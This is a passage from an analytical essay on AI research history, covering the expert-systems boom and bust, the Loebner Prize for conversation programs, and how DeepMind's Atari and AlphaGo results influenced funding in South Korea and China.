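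The AI groups at large companies also alarmed Schank. He said there weren't enough trained people to staff them, and that many members had come from elsewhere and "read an AI book". He expected the groups to disappoint their employers. Company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government would turn against AI, including the parts of the field where nobody had made promises.

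An audience member from a large company confirmed some of this. The company's AI group had four people, who knew "very little" AI and said so openly. They wanted to make modest improvements in how the company handled information, not to do research, and had started to drop the term "AI" to keep expectations down. Another audience member said some people who had started with a book and a tutorial had become competent after a few years' work and could serve as the field's lab technicians. Schank welcomed such people but doubted they could do research.

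There was little disagreement that the boom was drawing scientists away from research, and a critic of the boom and one of its funders gave the same account. The same audience member said that applications had "siphoned off" much of the field's PhD-level talent. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, who was far more cheerful than Schank, said that the new industry had no engineers of its own, so scientists who would otherwise have been doing research were filling the gap. He also said that DARPA was keeping its basic AI programme at about the same level and adding Strategic Computing on top. Research funding was therefore rising while some of the people able to use it were leaving. Nobody on the panel estimated how many had left.

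John McDermott, the designer of XCON, questioned whether disappointment would make sponsors withdraw. He said they might misjudge what expert systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how well the finished systems would perform. But he argued that sponsors would become better informed on each point and would keep paying as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. An audience member objected that the companies relying on books and tutorials did have high expectations and were receiving much of the big money. When asked for successful systems other than his own, McDermott named several but didn't know how much money they had saved.

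B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University argued that AI had justified its funding. He later protested that the magazine that published his remarks had garbled them, so the printed details are unreliable. He probably did forecast an "AI dusk", something gentler than an AI winter, since an audience member repeated the phrase later in the session.

Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, suggested that applied work could help general research. The engineers who improved steam engines were trying to solve practical problems, but one of them, Sadi Carnot, helped found thermodynamics by asking what limits an engine's efficiency. Expert systems might have led to a theory of knowledge in the same way. The analogy depends on builders having the time and training to ask such questions, and Schank complained that many had neither.

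### The collapse

Companies that bought expert-system software had to hire new experts to maintain it. These specialists were scarce and therefore expensive, and few companies could afford a team like DEC's. The shells sold poorly because customers wanted systems that already contained the relevant knowledge. The market for specialized Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, after general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun became a cheaper way to run the same programs.

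Selling research-based software did not by itself doom a field. Relational databases also began as bold ideas in laboratories, and start-ups with close ties to universities brought them to market at about the same time as expert systems. They became standard in large companies and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. Expert systems provoked a backlash because too few buyers could use them profitably.

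DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office that year, regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming and cut the AI budget deeply. The agency shifted its computing money towards high-performance machines for numerical work. Wider budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. DARPA had disappointments of its own, so this history can be explained without Schank's chain of angry company presidents. In Japan, the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the machines it had promised, which were supposed to converse and reason.

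Drew McDermott's worst case had largely come true within his five years, but some start-ups survived until the late 1990s. The British firm Logica bought the Carnegie Group only in 1998, and Inference, another leading company, lasted until 1999. People also continued to use and research expert systems. Liebowitz (1997) reports in *Worldwide Perspectives and Trends in Expert Systems* that three world congresses in the 1990s included close to 800 papers from about 50 countries. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily while American funding was falling.

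DARPA and companies both cut their spending on AI, but exactly how much is less clear. AAAI's finances give some idea of how far companies pulled back. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that trade shows and magazine advertising brought the association substantial income in the 1980s. By early 1993, according to AAAI's published minutes, its finance committee was reporting that exhibit revenue had "plummeted" and that membership had been falling for two years. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s (Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*).

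Many people in company AI groups continued their work under other names. By 1994, according to the trade article *Artificial Intelligence*, the phrase "AI inside" had become "poison" for a product, and companies found it wise to hide their use of the technology. Developers kept writing if-then rules for business software but called them "business logic".

New PhDs had a harder time finding jobs. In an online discussion in August 1992, Steven Vere reported almost no job advertisements in AAAI's magazine or recruiting at its conferences. Another participant considered anyone who had finished an AI doctorate in the past few years a victim. Desimone (1992) disputed that industry had lost interest, but agreed that larger American companies were cutting fundamental AI research in favor of shorter-term applied work. These are impressions from an internet forum rather than statistics, but both sides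 described fewer industrial jobs in basic research.

Universities changed more slowly. *Between the Booms* found no evidence that AI courses vanished or that established professors left the field in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The bust therefore hurt newcomers most, including those who had come to do research.

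### What remained for general AI

The boom left AI with a firmer place in universities. In 1968 the recommended American curriculum for computer science offered AI as an advanced elective. By 1991 AI was one of ten subjects that every student was supposed to cover, though for only nine lecture hours. Some of the government's projects also had lasting results. DARPA's speech recognition work progressed well, and the vehicle research it funded at Carnegie Mellon laid a foundation for later self-driving cars. Senator adds that the difficulty of writing rules by hand encouraged research on machine learning, which might acquire them automatically.

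Even Schank gave an argument for commercial work. He wrote in 1983 that if AI had offered only theories of the mind, sponsors would have supported it like psychology or linguistics, "that is, hardly at all". Large grants had let university researchers pursue mostly what they liked because funders believed that useful technology would follow. On this view, the promise of products had been financing general research since before the boom, and the field would have lost its money sooner if it had refused to deliver any.

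Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to spend boom money on general AI. Doug Lenat, a former Stanford and Carnegie Mellon professor, wanted to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that encoding this knowledge would take about 2,000 years of human work. The project was funded by an industrial consortium that the US government sponsored to counter Japan, and it eventually accumulated 30 million rules. The boom in narrow products had therefore funded work toward general AI, but Lenat's method never produced a program that could educate itself by reading.

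These gains have to be weighed against the backlash. According to Senator, when government research money became scarcer, it tended to go to specific applications such as image understanding and planning instead of general approaches. Schank had feared this outcome, in which the failure of one narrow product made it harder to fund largely unrelated work.

*Between the Booms* views the winter more favorably, arguing that loss of faith in the dominant approach made room for others, including robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, probabilistic reasoning, and neural networks. The winter may well have helped these ideas spread, but it didn't produce all of them. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their influential method for training multi-layered neural networks in 1986, when attendance at AI conferences was at its peak. Judea Pearl's book on probabilistic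 reasoning came out in 1988.

The boom did little for neural networks, which matter most here because today's general-purpose systems are built on them. Patrick Winston of MIT didn't mention them in the leading AI textbook of the period, and Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in its main rival because early attempts had failed. A student who took up AI because of XCON would have learned to ignore the approach that eventually proved the most general. Hinton, who led the revival of neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defense. Meanwhile, an IBM group was building speech recognition on statistics from large collections of text, and nobody at IBM thought of this as AI.

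Expert systems attracted talent and funding far more clearly than chess did. Most of the money and most of the newcomers went into products. The smaller part that reached research mainly supported the rule-based methods that had drawn people in, as Jin and colleagues' study of prizes would suggest. Methods that turned out to be general benefited little, and the loss of grants and jobs among young researchers did real harm.

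The size of the loss from diversion depends on what the departing scientists would otherwise have done. Peter Hart turned to expert systems only after the money for his robot research ran out, so the commercial boom may have kept him in AI. Many others would probably have stayed in universities and worked on rules and logic, as most AI departments did. Schank was right that the companies were taking researchers away from basic science, but few of those researchers were likely to have been working on neural networks.

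## The Loebner Prize for conversation programs

Companies bought expert systems to save money, and any benefit to AI research was incidental. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, wanted to advance AI and thought a public contest would help. From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize went each year to the program its judges found most humanlike in typed conversation.

Loebner based the prize on a test of machine intelligence that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Turing argued that a computer should count as intelligent if nobody could tell it from a person. He predicted that by 2000 the average judge would pick out the computer no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Philosophers and AI researchers discussed the test for decades, but hardly anyone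 tried to run it.

### The first contest

The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the organizers knew no program could pass the test as Turing had described it, so they made it easier. Each contestant chose a single topic, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile".

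Six programs competed, on topics such as Burgundy wine, dry martinis and second-grade school subjects. Ten judges talked with each program and with two hidden people for about seven minutes at a time. The organizers found the judges through a newspaper advertisement and deliberately chose people without expertise in computing. The winner would receive $1,500, and Loebner promised $100,000 to the first program to pass the full test. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation gave about $80,000 towards the costs, more than fifty times the winner's prize.

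Each judge ranked the eight contestants from least to most human and marked where to divide those they thought were computers from those they thought were people. The two people had the highest average ranks. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", came next and won the prize. Five of the ten judges took it for a person. Judges made the same mistake three times with other programs, for a total of 8 out of 60 cases. Three judges also took one of the two people, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer, one of them because they thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

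Experts could easily tell the programs from the people. Most programs relied on techniques from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. One technique was to look for a keyword and print a matching stored sentence. Another was to repeat what the judge typed with the pronouns swapped, after a stock opening such as "Why do you need to tell me".

Weintraub's program used both tricks when a judge typed "Now I think I'm ready for some fun" and then complained about the weather. The word "weather" apparently triggered the old joke that everybody talks about it but nobody does anything about it. The program then asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". Neither trick requires understanding what the judge means. A few minutes later, the judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?", and the program echoed this as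 "aren't i?".

Weintraub's cleverest decision was to choose whimsical conversation as his topic. Because it is a style rather than a subject, a nonsensical reply could pass for whimsy. Shieber asked him afterwards how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rule against trickery forbade this. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole in the rules and fully deserved to win.

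### The argument over springs

Loebner (2003), in *Letters*, called himself "rabid" about holding the contest every year, and he insisted that somebody win it each time. He reasoned that people would put in the work if they could count on an award and had only to beat one another, not match somebody's idea of a perfect program. He wasn't worried about poor early winners, because he thought their weaknesses would encourage others to enter. He hoped the contest would advance AI and measure its progress, and his ultimate goal was total unemployment, with machines doing all the work.

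Shieber thought a prize suits a technology only if the prize has a clear purpose and the task lies just beyond what people can already do. His example of a success was the Kremer Prize. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course. Nobody was trying to build such aircraft, and Kremer wanted people to start. Aerodynamics, physiology and the other sciences involved were already well understood, so winning would take difficult engineering but no new basic discoveries. By the time Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor, several rival teams were also flying substantial distances.

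Shieber then imagined a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, awarded each year to whoever gets highest off the ground. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the airfoil in a year, so the next year's contestants build bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the prize committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Meanwhile, Leonardo has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, work that helps more in the long run but would never win the prize.

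The announcement was a dig at Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the first contest and concluded from it that AI had made little progress in twenty-five years. Shieber replied that the field's progress consisted of many small results, none of which yet gave a program an advantage in a full Turing test. He said AI researchers had stayed away from the contest because they had learned how complex language is, and knew that time spent trying to win was "not time spent furthering the field".

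Loebner answered that, because the contest recurred, entrants could pursue a long-term project and know there would still be a prize when they finished. He also argued that misdirected work can prove useful. For example, he suggested that an early craze for flying with springs might have given Mozart a smoother ride in the mail coach to Vienna, which Mozart complained about in 1781.

The joke has a point, but almost any effort might turn out to be useful, so that possibility is no reason to prefer a conversation contest to other work. Loebner's claims about incentives are easier to check because they are predictions about who would enter and what entrants would build.

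### Who entered

The museum boasted of more than 130 requests for application forms before the first contest, but according to Discover (1992), Epstein said he received few more programs than the six he accepted. Only three competed in 1992, when Weintraub won again. The numbers later recovered. Thirteen programs entered in 2008, when a rule change let in web-based ones, and *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) lists eleven. The later entrants, however, were mostly hobbyists and small companies.

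Weak winners did attract competitors, as Loebner had predicted. Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer, read the transcripts of earlier contests and thought he could beat programs that had taken others years. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, Hutchens (1997) explains that he limited himself to one month's work to show that the contest was futile. His program first looked for keywords with stored replies, then for common trick questions. If these and a sentence generator failed, it fitted the judge's words into one of hundreds of evasive templates. He had noticed that word-for-word repetition most often gave programs away, so he designed his to avoid it. The program won in 1996, but he had only improved the tricks.

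The contest could also put more serious work at a disadvantage. Thomas Whalen, who developed systems that answered typed questions about a particular subject, won in 1994, when the rules still restricted topics. After the organizers dropped this restriction in 1995, he lost to Weintraub. Whalen attributed his defeats to his refusal to use non sequiturs. He had found that judges disliked the answer "I don't know" but tolerated irrelevant remarks.

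Richard Wallace, who won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, is the best evidence that an annual prize could sustain someone's work. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* quotes him as saying that the prize "certainly motivated me". His program, ALICE, matched what people typed against a very long list of patterns, picked a ready-made answer and remembered nothing from one exchange to the next. Wallace suspected that people also mostly regurgitate canned answers, so he had little reason to look for a deeper method. He released the language he wrote the patterns in as free software, and more than 500 developers contributed to ALICE. The prize deserves some credit for attracting them, but adding more answers brought ALICE no closer to a general method.

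Several entrants turned their programs into products. Weintraub sold his. Rollo Carpenter, who won in 2005 and 2006, made programs that learned from conversations with people. MIT Technology Review's *how to be human* (2006) reports that he had begun working with a Japanese firm and hoped his bots would eventually replace call-center operators. Karl von Wendt, whose German company created the later winner Elbot, wrote in Salon's *Letters* that the company had entered for fun and learned some ways to improve its program. He thought a friendly virtual sales representative could bring a bank more revenue.

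No technique clearly passed from the contest into mainstream research. Entrants mostly borrowed from researchers. Hutchens's sentence generator chose each word according to the two before it, much as the mathematician Claude Shannon had done decades earlier. The contest had some contact with academic work, since the research paper *Human-Computer Conversation* discusses CONVERSE, the 1997 winner.

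Carpenter's plan to train programs on call-center records came closest to the methods that eventually succeeded. John Barnden, an AI researcher who judged the 2006 contest, thought it was worth trying. But IBM's speech researchers were already working this way in the 1980s, so the general idea did not depend on a Loebner winner.

Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield University computer scientist who judged the contest twice, doubted that it had much effect on language processing. He told the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* that few academics and none of the big technology companies had taken it up. The programs that later began to pass versions of the Turing test were general-purpose language models. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which Jones and Bergen got OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass by giving it carefully written instructions.

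### Why the laboratories stayed away

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee in its early years, tried to attract serious laboratories to the contest. He wanted programs to qualify for the final by passing tests of particular skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Loebner rejected the proposal, and Dennett resigned. Dennett thought passing the Turing test took "too much Disney and not enough science". He told Salon, "Don't expect aeronautical engineers to be interested in high-jump competitions."

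John Sundman, who wrote the Salon article, suspected that AI researchers feared embarrassment, because they had been promising conversation for decades and the contest showed the public how far they were from achieving it. That fear may well have played a part, but Whalen's experience supports Dennett, because a laboratory with a better program could reasonably have expected to lose. In 2013 somebody unofficially entered Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and it came fourteenth.

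Loebner's conduct may also have kept people away, so better rules might not have been enough to win researchers over. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of AI's founders, offered $100 to anyone who could stop what he called an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor, because a winner of the grand prize would end the contest and so earn the $100. A lawyer for the center that ran the contest said several hosts and sponsors had withdrawn because of Loebner's website, where he campaigned for legal prostitution. Loebner denied that this was the reason.

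If researchers stayed away, the prize can't have diverted many of them from general methods. Shieber's own explanation for the lack of entrants implies that the diversion was small, though he called the prize "at best a diversion of effort and attention". Damage to the field's reputation was a more realistic danger, since a remark like Epstein's could persuade outsiders that AI had made no progress since the 1960s.

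From 2014 to 2018 the contest took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing broke codes during the war. Steve Worswick, who won the contest five times, recalled that the audience there was usually "little old ladies on a day out". Loebner died in 2016, which left the contest without funding. In *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), the organizer wrote that the venue gave the contest too little public exposure to win sponsors, and that the same few entrants and technologies kept returning.

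The last Loebner Prize was held at Swansea University in 2019. It had no hidden human competitors, and members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports that the event drew more than 300 visitors and included workshops for over 200 schoolchildren.

### When prizes help research

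Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, distinguishes inducement prizes, which sponsors announce in advance to get people to attempt something, from recognition prizes. The Kremer and Loebner prizes were both inducement prizes. But Kremer's rules awarded nothing until an aircraft had flown the course, so nobody could win with springs. Loebner in effect offered two prizes, an annual one that contestants could win with old tricks and a $100,000 one that they had no realistic chance of winning. The larger prize became even harder to win when he required the winner to handle sound and images, and neither prize gave anyone a reason to do research of intermediate difficulty.

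A prize can also fail because its task is too easy. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman offered $1,000 for an electric motor no more than 1/64 of an inch on each side, hoping to inspire new methods of miniaturization. But as one reader recalled in Salon, an engineer won the next year using conventional techniques on a small scale.

The Kremer Prize is a weaker precedent than it seems. It took eighteen years to produce human-powered aircraft, which was all Kremer had asked for, and Shieber doesn't argue that it advanced aviation more widely. A conversation prize that worked as well might have produced good conversation programs and done nothing else for AI.

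One famous success also can't establish a general rule. *Innovation Inducement Prizes* calls for careful empirical evaluation of such prizes, and Rethink Priorities found relatively little published research on large prizes. Shieber's two conditions are plausible, and the Loebner record fits them, but nobody has tested them properly.

Shieber suggested that Loebner's money should instead reward particular discoveries that brought Turing's goal closer, even if they gave a program no advantage in a contest. A committee of experts would make an award only when a discovery deserved one. This would have resembled the recognition prizes that Jin and colleagues linked to faster growth in the winning topics. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, Shieber concluded in 2016 that no suitable inducement prize for general AI was possible in the short term.

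### Publicity without an achievement

These faults came from the contest's design, and a better contest could avoid them, so they are not evidence that publicity in general attracts the wrong people. The Loebner Prize drew hobbyists partly because one person with a home computer could win it, and they worked on evasive replies because the judges rewarded such replies.

The first contest shows that attention need not depend on scientific merit. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue. Well-known companies paid for some of the early contests. A computing dictionary's entry, *Loebner Prize*, lists Apple, IBM's Center for Natural Computing and Motorola among past sponsors. But this money went towards staging the contest, and there is no sign that the publicity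 brought AI research any more funding.

The case provides much less evidence about the effects of publicity for an impressive achievement, because the winning programs impressed few people who used them. Several of the 1991 judges had tried ELIZA during their interviews and were disappointed because they had expected something better. When a reporter from Discover congratulated Weintraub's program on its win and asked how it felt, the program began its reply by repeating the question.

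## Atari games, AlphaGo and the government money that followed

Unlike the Loebner Prize winners, DeepMind's game-playing programs impressed AI researchers as well as the public, so they are a better test of the effect of publicity for a real achievement. In 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. Google then bought the company. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul, and two days after the match ended, South Korea's government promised a trillion won for AI.

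### Learning from the screen

DeepMind's Atari program received roughly the same information as a human player: the last four frames of the game as small gray pictures, a list of possible joystick moves, and the change in the score. Its programmers did not specify what a ball or a paddle was. The program used reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that bring a reward.

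A neural network took in the frames and estimated a value for each possible move. The value was the number of points the program could expect from then on if it made that move and played well afterwards, with later points counting slightly less than immediate ones. The program usually chose the move with the highest value, but sometimes it moved at random because it might otherwise never have found better moves.

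After each move, the program calculated an improved estimate, called the target:

target = points just scored + 0.99 × value of the best move on the next screen

Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. The program moves left and scores one point, and the network estimates the value of the best move on the next screen at 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or 2.485, so the program adjusts the network to raise its estimate for moving left slightly, from 2.0 towards 2.485. Over millions of these corrections, the estimates also rise for moves that set up a score, even if the points arrive several seconds later.

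This method, Q-learning, dates from 1989, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned in a similar way soon afterwards. With large networks, the learning tended to fail. Successive frames are almost identical, so a network that trained on them in order kept adapting to the last few seconds and losing what it had learned before. DeepMind had the program store up to a million past moments and train on random samples of them. The network also helped compute the targets it was trained on, so its errors could compound. A later version computed the targets with an older copy of the network, which the program updated only at intervals.

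In the 2013 paper, the program played seven games, outscoring earlier learning methods on six and a skilled human player on three. By 2015 DeepMind had tried it on 49 games with the same network design and settings, and it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29. It made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

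Each game needed its own network, trained from scratch on the equivalent of 38 days of play, but the same learning procedure worked unchanged on shooting, racing and boxing games.

### What Google bought

Google's purchase of DeepMind became public in January 2014, about five weeks after the Atari paper appeared. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind had no product on sale and little else to show the public, so the Atari results might seem to explain the purchase.

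The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because a deal of this size usually takes more than five weeks to negotiate and Google was already buying expertise in neural networks. In March 2013 it had bought a tiny company that Geoffrey Hinton had formed with two students. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), Google sent Hinton and other senior researchers to London to examine DeepMind's work before the purchase. The Atari program was probably the best evidence available to them that DeepMind's team was good. But the buyers were experts who could judge the research themselves, and they didn't need newspaper headlines to notice it.

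Google's purchase gave DeepMind a budget that few investors would have supported for so long. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million and staff costs of more than £450 million. Google's parent company also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had started it in 2010 to build general AI, so Google's money went to people already working on general methods and let them hire many more.

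Some of those recruits would have worked on similar problems in universities or at other companies, and DeepMind already had wealthy backers before Google bought it. Elon Musk, one of those backers, later said he helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he was uneasy about Google's control of DeepMind. If so, the purchase also helped bring about a second laboratory devoted to general AI.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

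Shortly before the match with Lee, Hassabis called Go "the pinnacle of game AI research" and the field's grand challenge since Deep Blue, according to the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). Go had too many possible moves for brute force, and it had no reliable evaluation function because a stone, unlike a chess queen or pawn, has no fixed value.

DeepMind dealt with the first problem by training a policy network, which estimates how likely a strong player is to make each move. After learning from 30 million positions in games people had played online, it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A search could then concentrate on a few plausible moves.

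DeepMind addressed the second problem with self-play. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in 80% of their games. DeepMind then had it play 30 million games and used positions from them to train a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. It took only one position from each game because the network could have memorized how a game ended if it had trained on several.

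During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. It ran many simulations, each following one line of play down the tree. At every position it chose the move with the highest sum of two numbers, the average result of the move so far and a bonus for moves that deserved more attention. In simplified form, the bonus is:

bonus = P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

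P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. Suppose the program has visited a position nine times. It has tried move A eight times, with an average result of 0.50, and move B once, with a result of 0.45. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2. A's bonus is 0.6 × 3 / 9, or 0.20, for a total of 0.70. B's bonus is 0.2 × 3 / 2, or 0.30, for a total of 0.75. The program therefore tries B next, although B has a slightly lower result and a lower probability, because one visit is little evidence of its value. If B keeps scoring 0.45, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to A.

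When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a game played very quickly from there to the end. When its time ran out, it played the move its simulations had tried most often. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, because the networks guided its search.

DeepMind found that AlphaGo's search worked better with candidate moves from the original policy network, trained on human games, than with those from the stronger copy improved through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider variety of good moves. The successor programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained without human games.

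### South Korea's trillion won

The match upset many South Koreans. A newspaper's Go correspondent described a gloomy night when many people drank, according to the South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal*. Lee lost the last game on March 15, 2016, and two days later the government announced its plan to spend 1 trillion won over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that private companies would set up a research institute near Seoul and the government would then pay for the institute's core projects. The president also announced a council to reform the country's research spending.

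President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. This is unusually direct evidence of a funder's motives, but a ministry is unlikely to have designed a five-year program in two days, and the government had been funding Exobrain, a question-answering project, since 2013. The match probably enlarged and sped up a plan that officials already had in some form.

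The trillion won included 138.8 billion that the government had already budgeted for 2016. The remaining 861.2 billion, spread evenly over four years, is about 215 billion a year, or 55% more than in 2016. People doubted at the time how much of the money was new, since the comparison with 2016 doesn't account for growth that would have happened anyway.

Later in 2016, 이, a researcher at the government's science-planning institute, estimated how much existing spending would grow. *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of priorities for AI investment, put the 2016 budget slightly lower, at 135.2 billion won, and projected that existing spending would reach 166.4 billion a year by 2020. The government would therefore have spent 744.1 billion over the five years without the plan. The plan added only about 260 billion, a quarter of the advertised sum. Over the last four of those years, that was roughly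 64 billion a year, or 42% more than the government was already likely to spend.

This was still a substantial increase, but small compared with Google's spending. At GovInsider's exchange rate, 260 billion won was about $220 million, and DeepMind spent more than twice that on staff in 2019 alone.

Probably little of the existing money supported methods like AlphaGo's. In the 2016 budget, machine learning got 2.9 billion won, about 2% of the total, while brain science got 47.6 billion. The categories probably exaggerate the contrast, since separate programs for vision and language must have used machine learning too. But the experts 이 surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important core AI technology, and 이 recommended spending some of the extra money on it. Existing plans gave machine learning 18.9 billion won over five years. A tenth of the new money would have more than doubled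 that, so even a small share could have significantly helped the country's work on general methods.

Ministries and companies were soon competing for the money, and some relabeled existing projects as AI, according to the same study. This relabeling inflates any count of the inflow, because the projects and their staff were already there before the match.

Some Korean academics complained that the plan favored industry. The existing budget offers little evidence for their complaint, since 88% of its spending on research projects went to basic and other early-stage research. The new plans offer stronger evidence. Companies were to run the institute, and a follow-up plan that ETNews reported in May 2016 called for commercial language and vision technology by 2018 and for AI at that year's Pyeongchang Winter Olympics. A laboratory that has to deliver a product in two years is unlikely to spend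 that time on a new learning method. The experts in the investment study instead asked for long-term basic research and more people with doctorates, and advised against crash courses and certificates.

### What South Korea had to show for it

Companies reacted quickly. By September 2017, LG Electronics had opened an AI laboratory, the messaging company Kakao was developing AI with Hyundai Motor, and SK Telecom was helping Seoul National University train students in AI theory. The South China Morning Post article that lists these projects also quotes two skeptical professors. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" and that the number of software engineers had fallen for more than ten years before recently recovering. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university,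 saw little change in the research but was glad that government and business had begun to take AI seriously.

Four years after the match, Jo and Bu wrote in *One Day, Artificial Intelligence Approached... AI Innovation Trapped in Talent Shortage* that the shortage of people was still holding Korean AI back. Money can arrive within a year or two of a famous event, but a student who started a degree because of the match would not have finished a doctorate until well into the 2020s.

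The research institute opened in October 2016 and seems to have stayed small. *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, an entry in BounceWatch's startup database, probably describes the same organization, since the founding year and English name match. It lists 14 employees, who work on AI for finance and on animated characters that talk with people. A startup database isn't a reliable guide to what an institute has achieved, but the organization described there bears little resemblance to the "pivot" of national research that the science ministry had promised.

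The government's later decisions also suggest disappointment. In October 2024 it opened another national laboratory in Seoul and promised it 94.6 billion won by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Korea opens nat'l AI research lab to boost AI competitiveness* (2024). This time it chose KAIST and three other universities to run the research hub, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI G3 Leap* reports, which was closer to what the academics who complained in 2016 had wanted.

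Korean commentators disagree about the decade after the match. *Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT*, a 2023 column in The Asia Business Daily, credits company investment and steady government support for the country's considerable progress since its initial shock. As the tenth anniversary approached, another column in the same newspaper asked why South Korea had failed to take full advantage of the "Lee Sedol effect". A 2026 Financial News commentary expressed hope that Hassabis would help the government obtain its own world-class AI model, which was still a goal ten years after the match.

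Some evidence supports the favorable view. Stanford University's annual AI Index lists five notable AI models from South Korea, according to a review of the index, *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권, 2026). This is a respectable number for a country of its size, and the models are a better sign of work on general methods than a new company laboratory is. But the same review has a chapter on talented people leaving for other countries. Nobody has traced the models to the 2016 money, and the success of ChatGPT from late 2022 gave Korean companies a more recent and urgent reason to build them.

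DeepMind also benefited from the anniversary, as the match was still bringing it business with the government ten years later. In April 2026, Hassabis gave Lee, by then a professor, a plaque at a Google event in Seoul, pictured in The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). The same week, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a partnership with South Korea's science ministry, which it said would support local talent.

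### China's "Sputnik moment"

The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo affected China much as Sputnik had affected the United States. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the United States sharply increased its spending on science. Huge Chinese audiences followed AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

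China's AI policy is older than either match, though the order of events fits the story. In July 2015 the government listed AI among the eleven priorities of its "Internet Plus" program for modernizing the economy. In May 2016 the country's main planning agency and other ministries issued a three-year plan for AI under the same program, according to a timeline by SPRi, South Korea's software policy institute. That plan came two months after the match in Seoul and more than a year before the supposed response to Ke Jie's defeat, but it carried out a priority the government had set before AlphaGo played any professional.

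SPRi's timeline also shows many governments doing the same thing. Japan set up a council on AI strategy in April 2016, and the United States published a national research plan in October. Some officials in these countries may have had AlphaGo in mind, but neither country had seen its own champion lose. Both governments were also responding to several years of rapid progress in speech and image recognition, which would have continued even if DeepMind had never worked on Go.

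In 2017 two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told *The New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo had made a deep impression on officials and helped bring in new money. They were in a position to know, though advisers who want funding have reason to like the comparison with Sputnik. AlphaGo most plausibly enlarged an existing policy and raised its priority, as it did in South Korea. The Chinese authorities also stopped broadcasters from showing AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie live, which is odd if the event was supposed to rouse the nation.

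The victory was also useful in American politics. In 2021 a commission on AI and national security published a 756-page report urging the United States to win the "artificial intelligence era". Cook (2021) points out in *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* that AlphaGo was the report's first example of a breakthrough. The match was five years old by then, so citing it was more likely to persuade legislators than to inform them.

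### The researchers who study games

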